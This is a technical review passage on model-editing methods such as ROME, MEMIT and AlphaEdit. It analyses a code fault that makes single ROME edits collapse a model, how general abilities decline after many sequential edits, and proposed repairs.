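The published denominator is always positive because k∗ appears on both sides of C⁻¹, and C is an invertible covariance matrix. The denominator in the code has a different key on each side, so it isn't guaranteed to be positive. It is close to the published one when the two keys are similar, but it can be almost zero when they are not.

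The fault is easy to miss because the edit still succeeds. Multiplying the coded update by k⁰ cancels the denominator and leaves v∗ − Wk⁰, exactly the change needed to return the new value. The model therefore gives the new answer to the edited prompt however small the denominator is. For any other key k, the output moves by

(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k / k∗ᵀC⁻¹k⁰) · (v∗ − Wk⁰)

and a tiny denominator makes this change enormous.

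Yang, Sun and colleagues followed *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* with a second paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), which independently found the same fault. It measured the fraction's numerator and denominator separately, comparing the collapse cases with 1,000 ordinary edits.

| Model | Numerator, collapse | Numerator, ordinary | Denominator, collapse | Denominator, ordinary |
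|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 168.55 | 79.91 | 0.04 | 9.60 |
| GPT-J | 140.27 | 88.69 | 0.04 | 12.78 |
| Llama 2 | 4.57 | 16.52 | 0.01 | 2.63 |

The denominators differ by a factor of more than 200, while the numerators differ by a factor of four at most. A rough calculation shows why this ruins the whole model. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 dimensions, so with the correct formula a typical unrelated key receives about 1/80 of the residual. If the correct denominator is about 9.6, using 0.04 instead multiplies that share by 240, so a typical unrelated token receives about three times the full residual, whatever the text is about.

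Both groups repaired the code by using k∗ throughout. Gupta and colleagues called their version r-ROME, and Yang and colleagues called theirs C-ROME. On the collapse cases, the highest perplexity after an edit fell from above 25,000 in both GPT models to 71 in GPT-2 XL and 52 in GPT-J, close to the unedited values. In Llama 2 it fell from above 10,000 to 33.

The repair also slightly improved ordinary edits to GPT-J. Across 5,000 separate edits, Gupta and colleagues found that generalization rose from 96.3 to 99.1 percent and specificity from 75.8 to 80.6 percent, though GPT-2 XL did not improve overall. Some of the spillover that earlier studies measured after ROME edits to GPT-J may therefore have come from this fault. r-ROME does not prevent the gradual decline that follows many edits.

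### Why the first word has an unusual key

The code mixed the two keys in every edit, but only a few edits broke the model. The difference comes from how these models process the first token. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to the first token of every prompt, which pushes its internal state in much the same direction whatever the word is. In Llama 2, this produced extreme internal values for 99.65 percent of the vocabulary.

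Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in the keys of GPT-2 XL. In the edited layer, the keys of first tokens lay at an average distance of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. When "China" starts a prompt, its key is therefore nearly the same as that of any other first word, and very different from its key after a prefix. As a result, k⁰ and k∗ differ so much that the denominator is close to zero.

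Several experiments support this explanation. The opening tokens of ordinary prompts had the same unusual keys, so the editing procedure did not create them. Adding random text before the prompts in the collapse cases made the keys normal. Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 normally survive these edits because their software places a special start token before the text, but they collapsed too when Yang and colleagues removed that token. The encoder of T5-3B, where the first token can attend to later ones, had no unusual first-token keys.

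A token's position encoding explains only part of the effect. When Yang and colleagues gave the first token the position encoding of the second, GPT-2 XL's average perplexity in the collapse cases fell from about 19,900 to 1,400, but GPT-J's hardly changed.

The first-token effect can also explain the results in *WilKE*. In GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens begin to converge about nine layers before the layer that ROME edits. In earlier layers they are as varied as other keys, so mixing k⁰ and k∗ should do little harm. An edit there would be safe regardless of where the model stores the fact. Once the states of all first tokens look alike, they can carry little information about the subject, which may be why causal tracing pointed to the early layers.

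Yang and colleagues did not explain the 21 cases in Llama 2. A likely reason is that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also produces extreme values at the first full stop in a text, even when there is a start token, as *House of Cards* (2024) found. In a bare prompt about "Clint Murchison, Jr.", the subject's last token is that first full stop. If a prefix contains an earlier full stop, the key at the end of the name should become ordinary, and the keys with and without the prefix would again differ sharply. No one seems to have tested this directly.

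Using k∗ throughout prevents the collapse, but the edited model may not produce the new fact unless some text comes before the subject. The corrected matrix returns the new value for k∗, but a prompt that opens with the subject still produces k⁰. On the collapse cases, C-ROME's efficacy was only 5 percent in GPT-2 XL, 31 percent in GPT-J and 19 percent in Llama 2. Adding one of the random prefixes before the test prompt raised it to 100, 100 and 91 percent.

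### Moving China to Antarctica

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (July 2026) tested the diagnosis in a reproduction, *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, using three ROME edits to GPT-2 XL that were not in the earlier studies. They applied the edits with a graphical tool they built, which reports the perplexity, the denominator and the size of the update after each edit.

| New statement | Subject | Place in prompt | Result |
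|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of Australia | several tokens | start | normal |
| The capital of Germany is Paris | one token | middle | normal |
| China is located on the continent of Antarctica | one token | start | collapse |

In the two harmless edits, the denominator and the norm of the update were both around 10, which is usual. In the China edit, both differed from this by three orders of magnitude, which implies a denominator of around 0.01 and an update norm of around 10,000. Perplexity rose about fiftyfold. If it started near 68, the value Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-2 XL, it ended at about 3,400, well above their threshold.

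Three edits are a small sample, and the two controls differ from the China edit in more than one way. Benz and colleagues ran a better control by repeating the China edit with r-ROME, and every measure returned to normal. Both versions write the same false statement into the same layer of the same model, so the collapse cannot be due to the way GPT-2 XL stores facts about China. Similarly, Hu and colleagues list an edit that begins "Germany is a part of the continent of" among their failures, but the edit to Germany's capital did no such harm when "Germany" came later in the prompt.

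This kind of collapse is therefore poor evidence that facts are closely connected to a model's wider behaviour. It is also only weak evidence that locate-and-edit methods are crude in principle, because ROME's published formula does not have the fault.

### Which methods are free of the fault

Besides r-ROME and C-ROME, Gupta and colleagues tested p-ROME, which uses the unprefixed key k⁰ throughout. It also avoids the mismatch but generalized less well than r-ROME in their tests of separate edits.

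MEMIT is safe because of its formula. For a single fact with key k and residual r, the MEMIT update simplifies to

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

where λ is the large constant that weights the old facts. The formula contains only one key, and its denominator can never fall below λ. This is a simpler explanation for MEMIT's resistance than the idea that facts need several layers. PMET, which mainly changes how MEMIT divides the residual between layers, should have the same protection.

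*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* introduces EMMET, a batched version of ROME that also uses its keys consistently. EMMET has a different numerical weakness, because inverting the matrix K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ can amplify small errors when the keys in a batch are too similar. The method adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry of that matrix to keep the calculation stable.

MEND and fine-tuning do not use ROME's fraction. Other methods can still break a model with one edit, but for different reasons. Yang and colleagues found that models often collapsed when edited with KN, an older method that changes individual neurons.

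The original ROME code is still in use. In a request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Gupta asked the maintainers of EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods, to adopt the corrected code. They added it as a separate option called r-ROME, so a researcher who selects plain ROME can still get the old behaviour. EasyEdit's ROME caused the collapse in the China example.

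Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) also used the library in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They found that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and that perplexity reached 21.8 million after one edit. MEMIT raised the mean only to 17.9, even with 1,000 facts in one batch. A few destructive edits probably account for much of ROME's increase, since none of the 1,000 ordinary edits that Yang and colleagues tested raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity by more than about 8 percent. When Holmov and colleagues set about a tenth of the edited matrix's weights to zero, perplexity in their worst case fell to 55, so most of the model's ability to predict text had survived the edit.

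## General abilities after many edits

A destructive edit is easy to notice because the model stops writing sentences. To detect slower damage, researchers edit one model dozens or thousands of times, then test it on tasks unrelated to the edited facts, such as solving a word problem or summarizing a conversation.

### The first warnings

Two groups ran such tests independently early in 2024. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used KN, MEND, ROME and MEMIT to make edits from zsRE in GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and Llama 2. They then tested the edited models, without worked examples, on eight tasks: solving arithmetic word problems, textual inference, answering two kinds of question about a passage, choosing a reply in a dialogue, summarizing chats, picking out names, and judging whether a text was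 positive or negative.

When ROME edited one fact after another, scores on general tasks fluctuated but drifted downwards. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA 1's scores to nearly zero on every task, although it changed less than 1 percent of the parameters. MEND and MEMIT can edit many facts in one operation, and in most cases scores fell as the batch grew. Repeated batches also lowered scores. Gu and colleagues attributed the decline to the size of the weight changes and proposed a fix called RECT, which discards the relatively minor parts of each change.

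Gupta and colleagues tracked the decline more closely in the same experiments in which they found disabling edits. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts and wrote them one at a time into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Every few edits, they tested the model on sentiment, paraphrase, inference and grammatical acceptability, using 200 examples for each task. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded until a breaking point, which came somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits. Well before then, task scores had been falling and the model had begun to lose earlier edits, even though no two edits shared a subject. At the breaking point, new edits, earlier edits and task performance all failed together. Abilities declined gradually under fine-tuning with a limit and suddenly under MEND.

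The sudden collapse of models after many ROME edits is consistent with the fault in ROME's code. Yang and colleagues found that about one in 258 edits to GPT-J was destructive, so a run of 1,000 random edits would almost certainly include one. The gradual decline needs another explanation, because it persists with the repaired code. The fault also can't be the only cause of collapse, because Gupta and colleagues saw a gradual decline and then a sudden one with MEMIT, which doesn't have the fault.

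### From wrong sums to silence

Both papers present most of their task results as curves, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) published exact scores at fixed edit counts in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*. They wrote CounterFact facts one at a time into several models, then ran standard benchmarks. The table shows results in percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and CommonsenseQA has five options per question.

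| Method | Edits | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 14.4 | 59.2 |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2 | 38.2 | 14.9 | 56.3 |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7 | 39.3 | 15.1 | 59.1 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3 | 37.7 | 9.9 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7 | 39.2 | 13.2 | 58.2 |
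| MEND | 1,000 | 45.7 | 39.8 | 16.0 | 58.6 |

After 50 ROME edits, the model scored close to chance on the four-option MMLU and on CommonsenseQA. After 100, it scored far below chance because it no longer produced valid answers. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models they tested returned an empty string or random characters whatever the input. KN had much the same effect on Llama 2 after ten edits.

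One GSM8K problem shows how a model's answers can get worse with more edits until it produces no output. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30 percent fewer in the third than in the second, for a total of 366. The unedited Llama 2 solved this correctly, and it gave the same solution after ten edits with ROME, MEMIT, PMET or MEND. After 50 ROME edits, it wrote a fluent explanation that ended in 9. After 50 MEMIT edits, it calculated the second and third months correctly but left out the first, and answered 306. After 100 edits, the MEMIT version gave the third month's figure, 126, as the total, and the ROME version produced no output.

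The code fault is unlikely to explain that ROME collapse. At the rate Yang and colleagues found for Llama 2, a set of 100 random edits has about a 9 percent chance of including a destructive one.

PMET and MEND appear harmless in this table, but Li and colleagues did not report how many of the 1,000 edits the models retained. A method that hardly changes a model would leave its abilities intact, and MEND had almost no effect on GPT-J when Meng and colleagues tested it with 10,000 edits.

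### Size and instruction tuning

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less of their general abilities after many edits. They tested this on Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size. The table gives MMLU scores in percent.

| Parameters | Unedited | 10 ROME edits | 50 ROME edits | 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| 410 million | 26.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
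| 1 billion | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 25.5 |
| 2.8 billion | 28.0 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 25.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| 12 billion | 26.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 25.9 |

These numbers do not support the conclusion. After ten ROME edits, the two middle-sized models did best and the two largest had almost stopped answering. All six scored close to chance even before editing, so the test can show that a model has stopped answering, but not that it has lost knowledge. For MEMIT, all twelve benchmark scores of the edited 2.8-billion-parameter model are identical to those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which suggests a copying error.

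Other comparisons of model size give mixed results. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 21.0 percent on MMLU both before and after 1,000 MEMIT edits, while the much larger Llama 2 had stopped producing answers by 500. But random guessing would score about 25 percent, so GPT-2 XL showed little ability that editing could damage. Ren and colleagues used ROME to edit their whole zsRE set, more than 1,000 facts, into Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Both models then gave almost no correct answers to anything. A larger model may tolerate a few more edits, but size did not prevent collapse, and none of these studies tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

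Li and colleagues also report that models trained to follow instructions decline more slowly. Their ROME results for Llama 2 are doubtful, because they may have scored the base model twice. The chat version scored 20.3 percent on GSM8K before editing and 15.3 after one edit, exactly what the base version scored after one edit. The two versions' MMLU scores also agree to within a tenth of a point at every ROME edit count. With MEMIT, the chat version did decline more slowly, losing 1.8 points on GSM8K after 100 edits compared with 4.5 for the base version. For Mistral 7B, the result depended on the editing method. After 100 ROME edits, the base model scored zero on MMLU and the instruction-tuned model 18.8 percent, but after 100 MEMIT edits, the base model scored 24.6 percent and the instruction-tuned model zero.

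### Reasoning tests and a retrieval baseline

Ren and colleagues' theory of weak directions predicts that damage accumulates. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning. AIME and MATH-500 contain competition-style mathematics problems, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Scores are percentages.

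| Method | Edits | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Mean of five maths tests | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 36.4 | 83.2 | 53.5 | 28.8 | 46.1 |
| ROME | 10 | 31.0 | 82.2 | 50.7 | 18.7 | 43.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 10 | 36.6 | 85.2 | 53.9 | 25.8 | 45.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 35.3 | 81.4 | 53.1 | 24.7 | 45.8 |

With MEND, every score fell to zero within ten edits. Scores had also collapsed by 100 edits with RECT, the repair proposed by Gu and colleagues. Small differences in the table mean little, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AlphaEdit's fall on GPQA-Diamond amounts to eight questions out of 198. But AlphaEdit clearly preserved the model's mathematical ability, while ROME destroyed it.

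AlphaEdit was less successful at editing facts. After sequential editing, the reasoning model gave the new answer to 46 percent of the edited questions and correctly answered 7.6 percent of the questions about the edits' consequences. Its reasoning sometimes overrode the edit. In one example, an edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert?", then reasoned that Eteocles was a Frankish prince and the son of Clovis I. It is unclear how much of this confusion came from the edit, since the unedited model was already poor at such questions.

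Ren and colleagues compared these methods with a simple alternative, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which stores the new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after the full zsRE sequence, SCR scored 84.4 percent on reliability and 46.4 percent on portability, while AlphaEdit scored 69.5 and 8.6 percent. ROME and MEMIT scored zero on both. SCR had the highest average of the four editing scores in every comparison across models and datasets, but it did not always have the highest individual scores. After single edits to Qwen3, for example, ROME's reliability was 68.5 percent and SCR's was 49.3 percent.

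SCR also has drawbacks. Answering a question took about twice as long with SCR as with AlphaEdit. Retrieval can also change unrelated answers. Once the store held the full sequence of facts, only 46 percent of them stayed the same word for word, though AlphaEdit kept only 1.3 percent unchanged. Ren and colleagues did not include SCR in the mathematics and science tests. Because SCR doesn't change the weights, it should preserve those abilities whenever it retrieves nothing, but irrelevant retrieved facts could still distract the model.

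Edited models were also tested with retrieved facts in their prompts. With this help, Llama 3.1 answered 84 percent of the questions about the edited facts correctly after ten ROME edits and none after 100. By then the model could not use an answer supplied in its prompt, so it had lost much more than the stored facts.

### Corrections to medical knowledge

Most of these experiments insert false facts, which might do more harm than true ones. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, inserted correct answers to medical exam questions that the models had got wrong. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

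Even single corrections had side effects. Before editing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered all the off-topic control questions in one of the two exam sets correctly. After a single edit, it answered 61.6 percent of them correctly with ROME, 64.8 percent with MEMIT and 86.7 percent with AlphaEdit.

The table shows general abilities after longer sequences of edits. In these tests, each edit added both the answer and a short explanation generated by the model. TriviaQA consists of factual questions with free-text answers.

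| Model | Method | Edits | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | none | 0 | 79.2 | 51.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama 8B | AlphaEdit | 100 | 78.5 | 48.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama 8B | MEMIT | 50 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3B | none | 0 | 70.4 | 33.8 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3B | AlphaEdit | 100 | 70.0 | 27.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3B | MEMIT | 50 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | none | 0 | 80.4 | 32.4 | 81.9 |
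| Qwen 7B | AlphaEdit | 100 | 80.0 | 35.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 7B | MEMIT | 50 | 79.5 | 27.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 7B | MEMIT | 100 | 77.6 | 21.8 | 1.1 |

AlphaEdit did more damage on MMLU than on the benchmarks above. After 100 AlphaEdit corrections, all of them true medical statements, accuracy on MMLU's medical subjects fell by 9.5 points in the larger Llama, 9.3 in the smaller one and 28.3 in Qwen. ROME and MEMIT did much worse. Qwen's TriviaQA and GSM8K scores rose slightly despite its loss on medical questions, so one or two benchmarks are not enough to show that an edited model is undamaged.

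### Which abilities fail first

Li and colleagues found that editing harms different abilities to roughly the same extent. This is true of models edited so much that they no longer produce any output, but less true of models with fewer edits. In their table, 100 MEMIT edits lowered Llama 2's GSM8K score by almost a third and its MMLU score by only 3 percent. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen lost nearly all of its GSM8K score after 100 MEMIT edits but kept most of its HellaSwag score.

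Longer solutions give errors more chances to occur. Suppose, as a made-up example, that editing lowers the chance of getting each step right by 1 percent. The chance of getting the whole solution right then falls by about 10 percent for ten steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 39 percent for fifty. The downloads problem fits this pattern, because the model got most of the arithmetic right but dropped one term.

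Part of the difference between benchmarks comes from scoring. A model that writes nonsense gets zero on GSM8K, but it still gets about 25 percent on a test that only compares the probabilities of four given endings. Mathematics scores also don't always collapse first. After 50 ROME edits, Llama 2 kept over a quarter of its original GSM8K score, while its CommonsenseQA score fell to chance level.

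None of these five studies tests programming, although Li and colleagues list it among the abilities researchers usually judge models by. Programming also requires many correct steps in a row, so it may be similarly fragile, but that is a guess.

### Why collapse comes at such different counts

The number of edits a model survives varies enormously, even for one method. The table compares results for MEMIT.

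| Source | Model | Edits | Still working after | Collapsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | medical, in sequence | – | 50 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | CounterFact, in sequence | 100 | 500 |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | zsRE, in sequence | 500 | 1,000 |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | CounterFact, one batch | 10,000 | – |

The studies differ most clearly in whether they edited facts in a batch or in sequence. Meng and colleagues solved for all 10,000 facts together, while the other groups changed the weights repeatedly, each time starting from an already altered model. The number of facts edited therefore means little without the number of separate updates. Gu and colleagues found that batch editing also caused some damage.

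Chen and colleagues and Ren and colleagues used the same Llama model, so its stored knowledge cannot explain the gap between 50 edits and 500. The long explanations in the medical edits also seem unlikely to be the cause, since Chen and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT collapsed even when the edits contained only short answers. The remaining differences include the exam-style prompts and the settings. Chen and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 in all three of their models, and that range may not suit Llama and Qwen equally well.

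Estimates of how many edits a model can survive also depend on the measure. Ren and colleagues concluded that MEMIT survives up to 500 edits because the model still gave 71 percent of the new answers, which is weak evidence about its other abilities. In another of their tables, MEMIT scores zero at 500 edits even with retrieved facts in the prompt, so the breaking point probably varies between runs. For ROME, Gupta and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. Ren and colleagues required the model to write the correct answer, and found that ROME's reliability on Llama 3.1 fell from 73 percent after 10 edits to 43 percent after 20 and 2 percent after 50.

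Some conflicting results probably come from differences in the software or its settings. In Li and colleagues' experiments, PMET did little harm to Llama 2 after 1,000 edits, but Mistral stopped producing answers after 20. In the same study, 100 edits with GRACE, a method that stores edits outside the original weights, reduced Llama 2's scores to zero on every benchmark. But Ren and colleagues found that GRACE left all unrelated answers unchanged, as its design would suggest. AlphaEdit's good record also depends on the model and settings. It failed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral in Ren and colleagues' sequential tests, and on Llama 3.1, changing one regularization constant raised its reliability from 37 to 67 percent.

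### What a falling score leaves open

These experiments show that repeated editing can destroy abilities unrelated to the edited facts, and that the damage usually grows with the number of edits. The cause is much less clear, because each new edit adds another fact, moves the weights further and brings another chance of a single bad update. Plotting scores against the number of edits cannot separate these effects. A useful control would make edits whose target answers are the ones the model already gives, or add random weight changes of the same size. None of the five studies reports such a control.

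Comparing methods on the same model is more helpful, because the stored facts are the same at the start. After 100 edits, the DeepSeek model averaged zero on mathematics with ROME and 53.1 percent with AlphaEdit. The model also retained more of the new facts with AlphaEdit, so its higher score wasn't simply the result of less editing. Most of ROME's damage in this case must therefore have come from the method itself.

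The medical results are more consistent with the view that facts are tied to wider knowledge. After 100 corrections with AlphaEdit, the larger Llama lost 9.5 points on medical subjects and 3.3 on the rest of MMLU, and the smaller one lost 9.3 and 3.1. If that view is right, damage should follow the topic of the edits, but overlapping keys could produce the same pattern with any tool that fails to separate them. Repeating the experiment with 100 corrections in law or geography would at least show whether the larger loss moves with the topic or whether performance on medical questions is easier to damage.

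## Why damage builds up in the weights

Editing methods differ widely in how many edits a model can take before its abilities degrade, so part of the damage must come from how the weight changes accumulate. Researchers have proposed several causes and, for most of them, a repair that removes the supposed cause. If the repaired model keeps its abilities, that supports the explanation, unless the repair also changed something else.

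### How to measure a changed matrix

The simplest measurement is the weight norm, a single number for the overall size of a matrix. These studies mostly use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

A matrix's singular values give more detail than its norm. Any matrix is a sum of separate channels, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each channel takes the part of the input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ and outputs it along the direction uᵢ. The largest singular value is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, and the squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 therefore has the same norm, 5, as one with singular values 5 and 0, but it stretches inputs by at most a factor of 4 rather than 5.

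The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. If an old key lies in the null space of an update, adding that update to the weights leaves the output for that key unchanged.

### Growing weights

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

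Larger weights can harm the model because every block adds its output to the same hidden state, so a few very large outputs outweigh the others. Before editing, layer 8's feed-forward output made up about 1 percent of the total length of all the blocks' outputs. After 10,000 edits, it made up 7 percent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 percent with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together made up 85 percent, which left the rest of the model with little influence on the next token.

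The proposed repair, ENCORE, makes two changes to MEMIT. It adds a penalty, λₙ‖W′ − W₀‖², on the distance between the new weights and the old. It also stops the search for a new value as soon as the new answer is the most probable token after every prefix. Before editing, Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it could already recall, while facts written with EMMET, the batched version of ROME, had a probability of 0.99. Early stopping lowered the probability of edited facts to 0.61. The table shows MEMIT's results on Llama 3 after all 10,000 edits. The first three columns are percentages on CounterFact's two-way tests, where guessing scores 50.

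| Version of MEMIT | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The norm penalty saved most of the edits, but the model's text stayed as repetitive as with standard MEMIT. Early stopping made the text less repetitive but did not save most of the edits. The penalty alone preserved most of Llama 2's general abilities, whereas preserving Llama 3's took both changes. Norm growth is therefore an important cause of the damage, but the extreme confidence of edited facts also does harm.

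The penalty also doesn't isolate the effect of size. It adds λₙ times the identity matrix to the matrix that MEMIT inverts, which restrains the update most along directions that old keys rarely use. Protecting those directions could help regardless of the overall norm. Gupta and colleagues also found that the same penalty improved AlphaEdit and EMMET much less than it improved MEMIT.

### A few oversized directions

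To see where the growth occurs, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, edited Llama 2 one fact at a time, added up the updates to one matrix, and measured the largest singular value of the sum.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 50 | 11 | 16 | 76 |
| 100 | 16 | 23 | 128 |
| 200 | 58 | 935 | 191 |

Updates that point in unrelated directions would raise this value slowly, while repeating the same update N times would multiply it by N.

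Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. They prove an upper limit on how far a key would have to shift after an edit for the matrix to return the same value as before, and this limit rises with the condition number. On their account, each edit makes the matrix more sensitive to the next one.

The measurements support a simpler explanation. The smallest singular value hardly changed during editing, so the condition number rose only because the largest one grew. The theorem is also less relevant to old facts, because their preservation depends on how far the output moves when the key stays the same. That movement is at most the key's length times the largest singular value of the summed updates, regardless of the condition number.

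Their repair, PRUNE, targets exactly those large values. After the last edit, it takes the summed update and compresses every singular value σ̂ that exceeds the original matrix's largest, σmax, to

σmax + log_α(σ̂/σmax)

where α sets the strength of the compression. After 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, Llama 2 scored almost zero on mathematics, summarization, question answering and textual inference. With PRUNE, its scores were close to those of the unedited model. Because Ma and colleagues applied the compression only once, after all the edits, the abilities must still have been recoverable from the weights. PRUNE also preserved many of the edits. It did little for MEND, however, extending its useful life from about 10 edits to 20.

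A related explanation is that the damage depends on which of the model's own directions an update disturbs. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 from only their strongest directions, those with the largest singular values. Directions that made up 5 percent of the sum of the singular values recovered 62.6 percent of the model's performance on four language tasks. However, most of these tasks have two possible answers, so guessing could account for much of that score.

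They then sorted the channels into ten groups by strength and added random noise of the same total size to one group at a time. Noise in the strongest groups caused sharp losses, while noise in the weakest had little effect. But the strongest groups contain fewer directions, so the same amount of noise disturbs each direction more. This makes it hard to tell whether the strongest directions are unusually fragile or were just disturbed more.

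Next, Zhang and colleagues applied 20 rounds of 100 MEMIT edits each. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, and by round 20 the dominant directions were nearly perpendicular to their original orientations. But the dominant part of the matrix as a whole changed sharply only after about round 15, when much of the damage had already occurred. This change may contribute to the final collapse, but it is less likely to have caused the initial decline.

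A repair method called REVIVE rewrites each update in terms of the original matrix's channels, as ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. It deletes every term in which uᵢ or vⱼ is a dominant direction and applies the rest. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, MEMIT's efficacy was 0.1 percent without REVIVE and 83.5 percent with it. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86 percent of their original performance on language-understanding tests.

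REVIVE also prevented most of the norm growth, which an earlier paper on editing anchor compression (2025) had reported. In layer 3 of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 when REVIVE filtered the updates. The repair therefore cannot separate the effect of direction from that of size. Without REVIVE, the sum of the matrix's absolute weights grew less than sixfold while its norm grew about 200-fold, so a small part of the matrix must have accounted for most of the growth in the norm.

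DeltaEdit, a 2025 method, starts from a third idea, that small amounts of interference from successive edits add up as "superimposed noise". With keys of 10,000 dimensions, the interference from one ROME edit is typically about 1 percent of its residual. Over 10,000 edits of similar size, this interference would add up to about one full residual if the contributions were in unrelated directions (√10,000 × 0.01 = 1), but to 100 if they were all in the same direction. Accumulated noise and oversized directions can therefore describe the same process, and the damage depends on how much the updates reinforce each other.

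This also helps explain why some repairs do little. RECT sets the smallest entries of each update to zero, and AdaEdit discards its weakest singular directions, so both leave the largest directions in place. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) wrote CounterFact facts into Llama 3 one at a time. After 300 edits, the model gave 84 percent of the new answers with RECT, 88 percent with PRUNE and 90 percent with AdaEdit. By 5,000 edits, the figure was zero for all three. ENCORE and REVIVE lasted longer in their own tests, but these used batches of 100, so 10,000 facts required only 100 updates.

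### Keeping updates away from old keys

AlphaEdit tries to prevent interference instead of trimming it afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of old keys, K₀, and compute K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the old keys use that direction.
2. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, and place them in the columns of a matrix Û.
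3. Form the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes everything except the part that lies along the little-used directions.
4. Allow only updates of the form ΔP. If Pk₀ = 0 for an old key k₀, then ΔPk₀ = 0 and the output for that key cannot change.

Since the old keys now seem safe, AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty for disturbing them. With new keys K₁ and residuals R, the update becomes

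R K₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

where the constant λ, usually 10, keeps the calculation stable.

The guarantee requires directions that no old key uses at all, and in practice there are none. K₀K₀ᵀ normally has only positive eigenvalues, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit treats weakly used directions as if they were unused.

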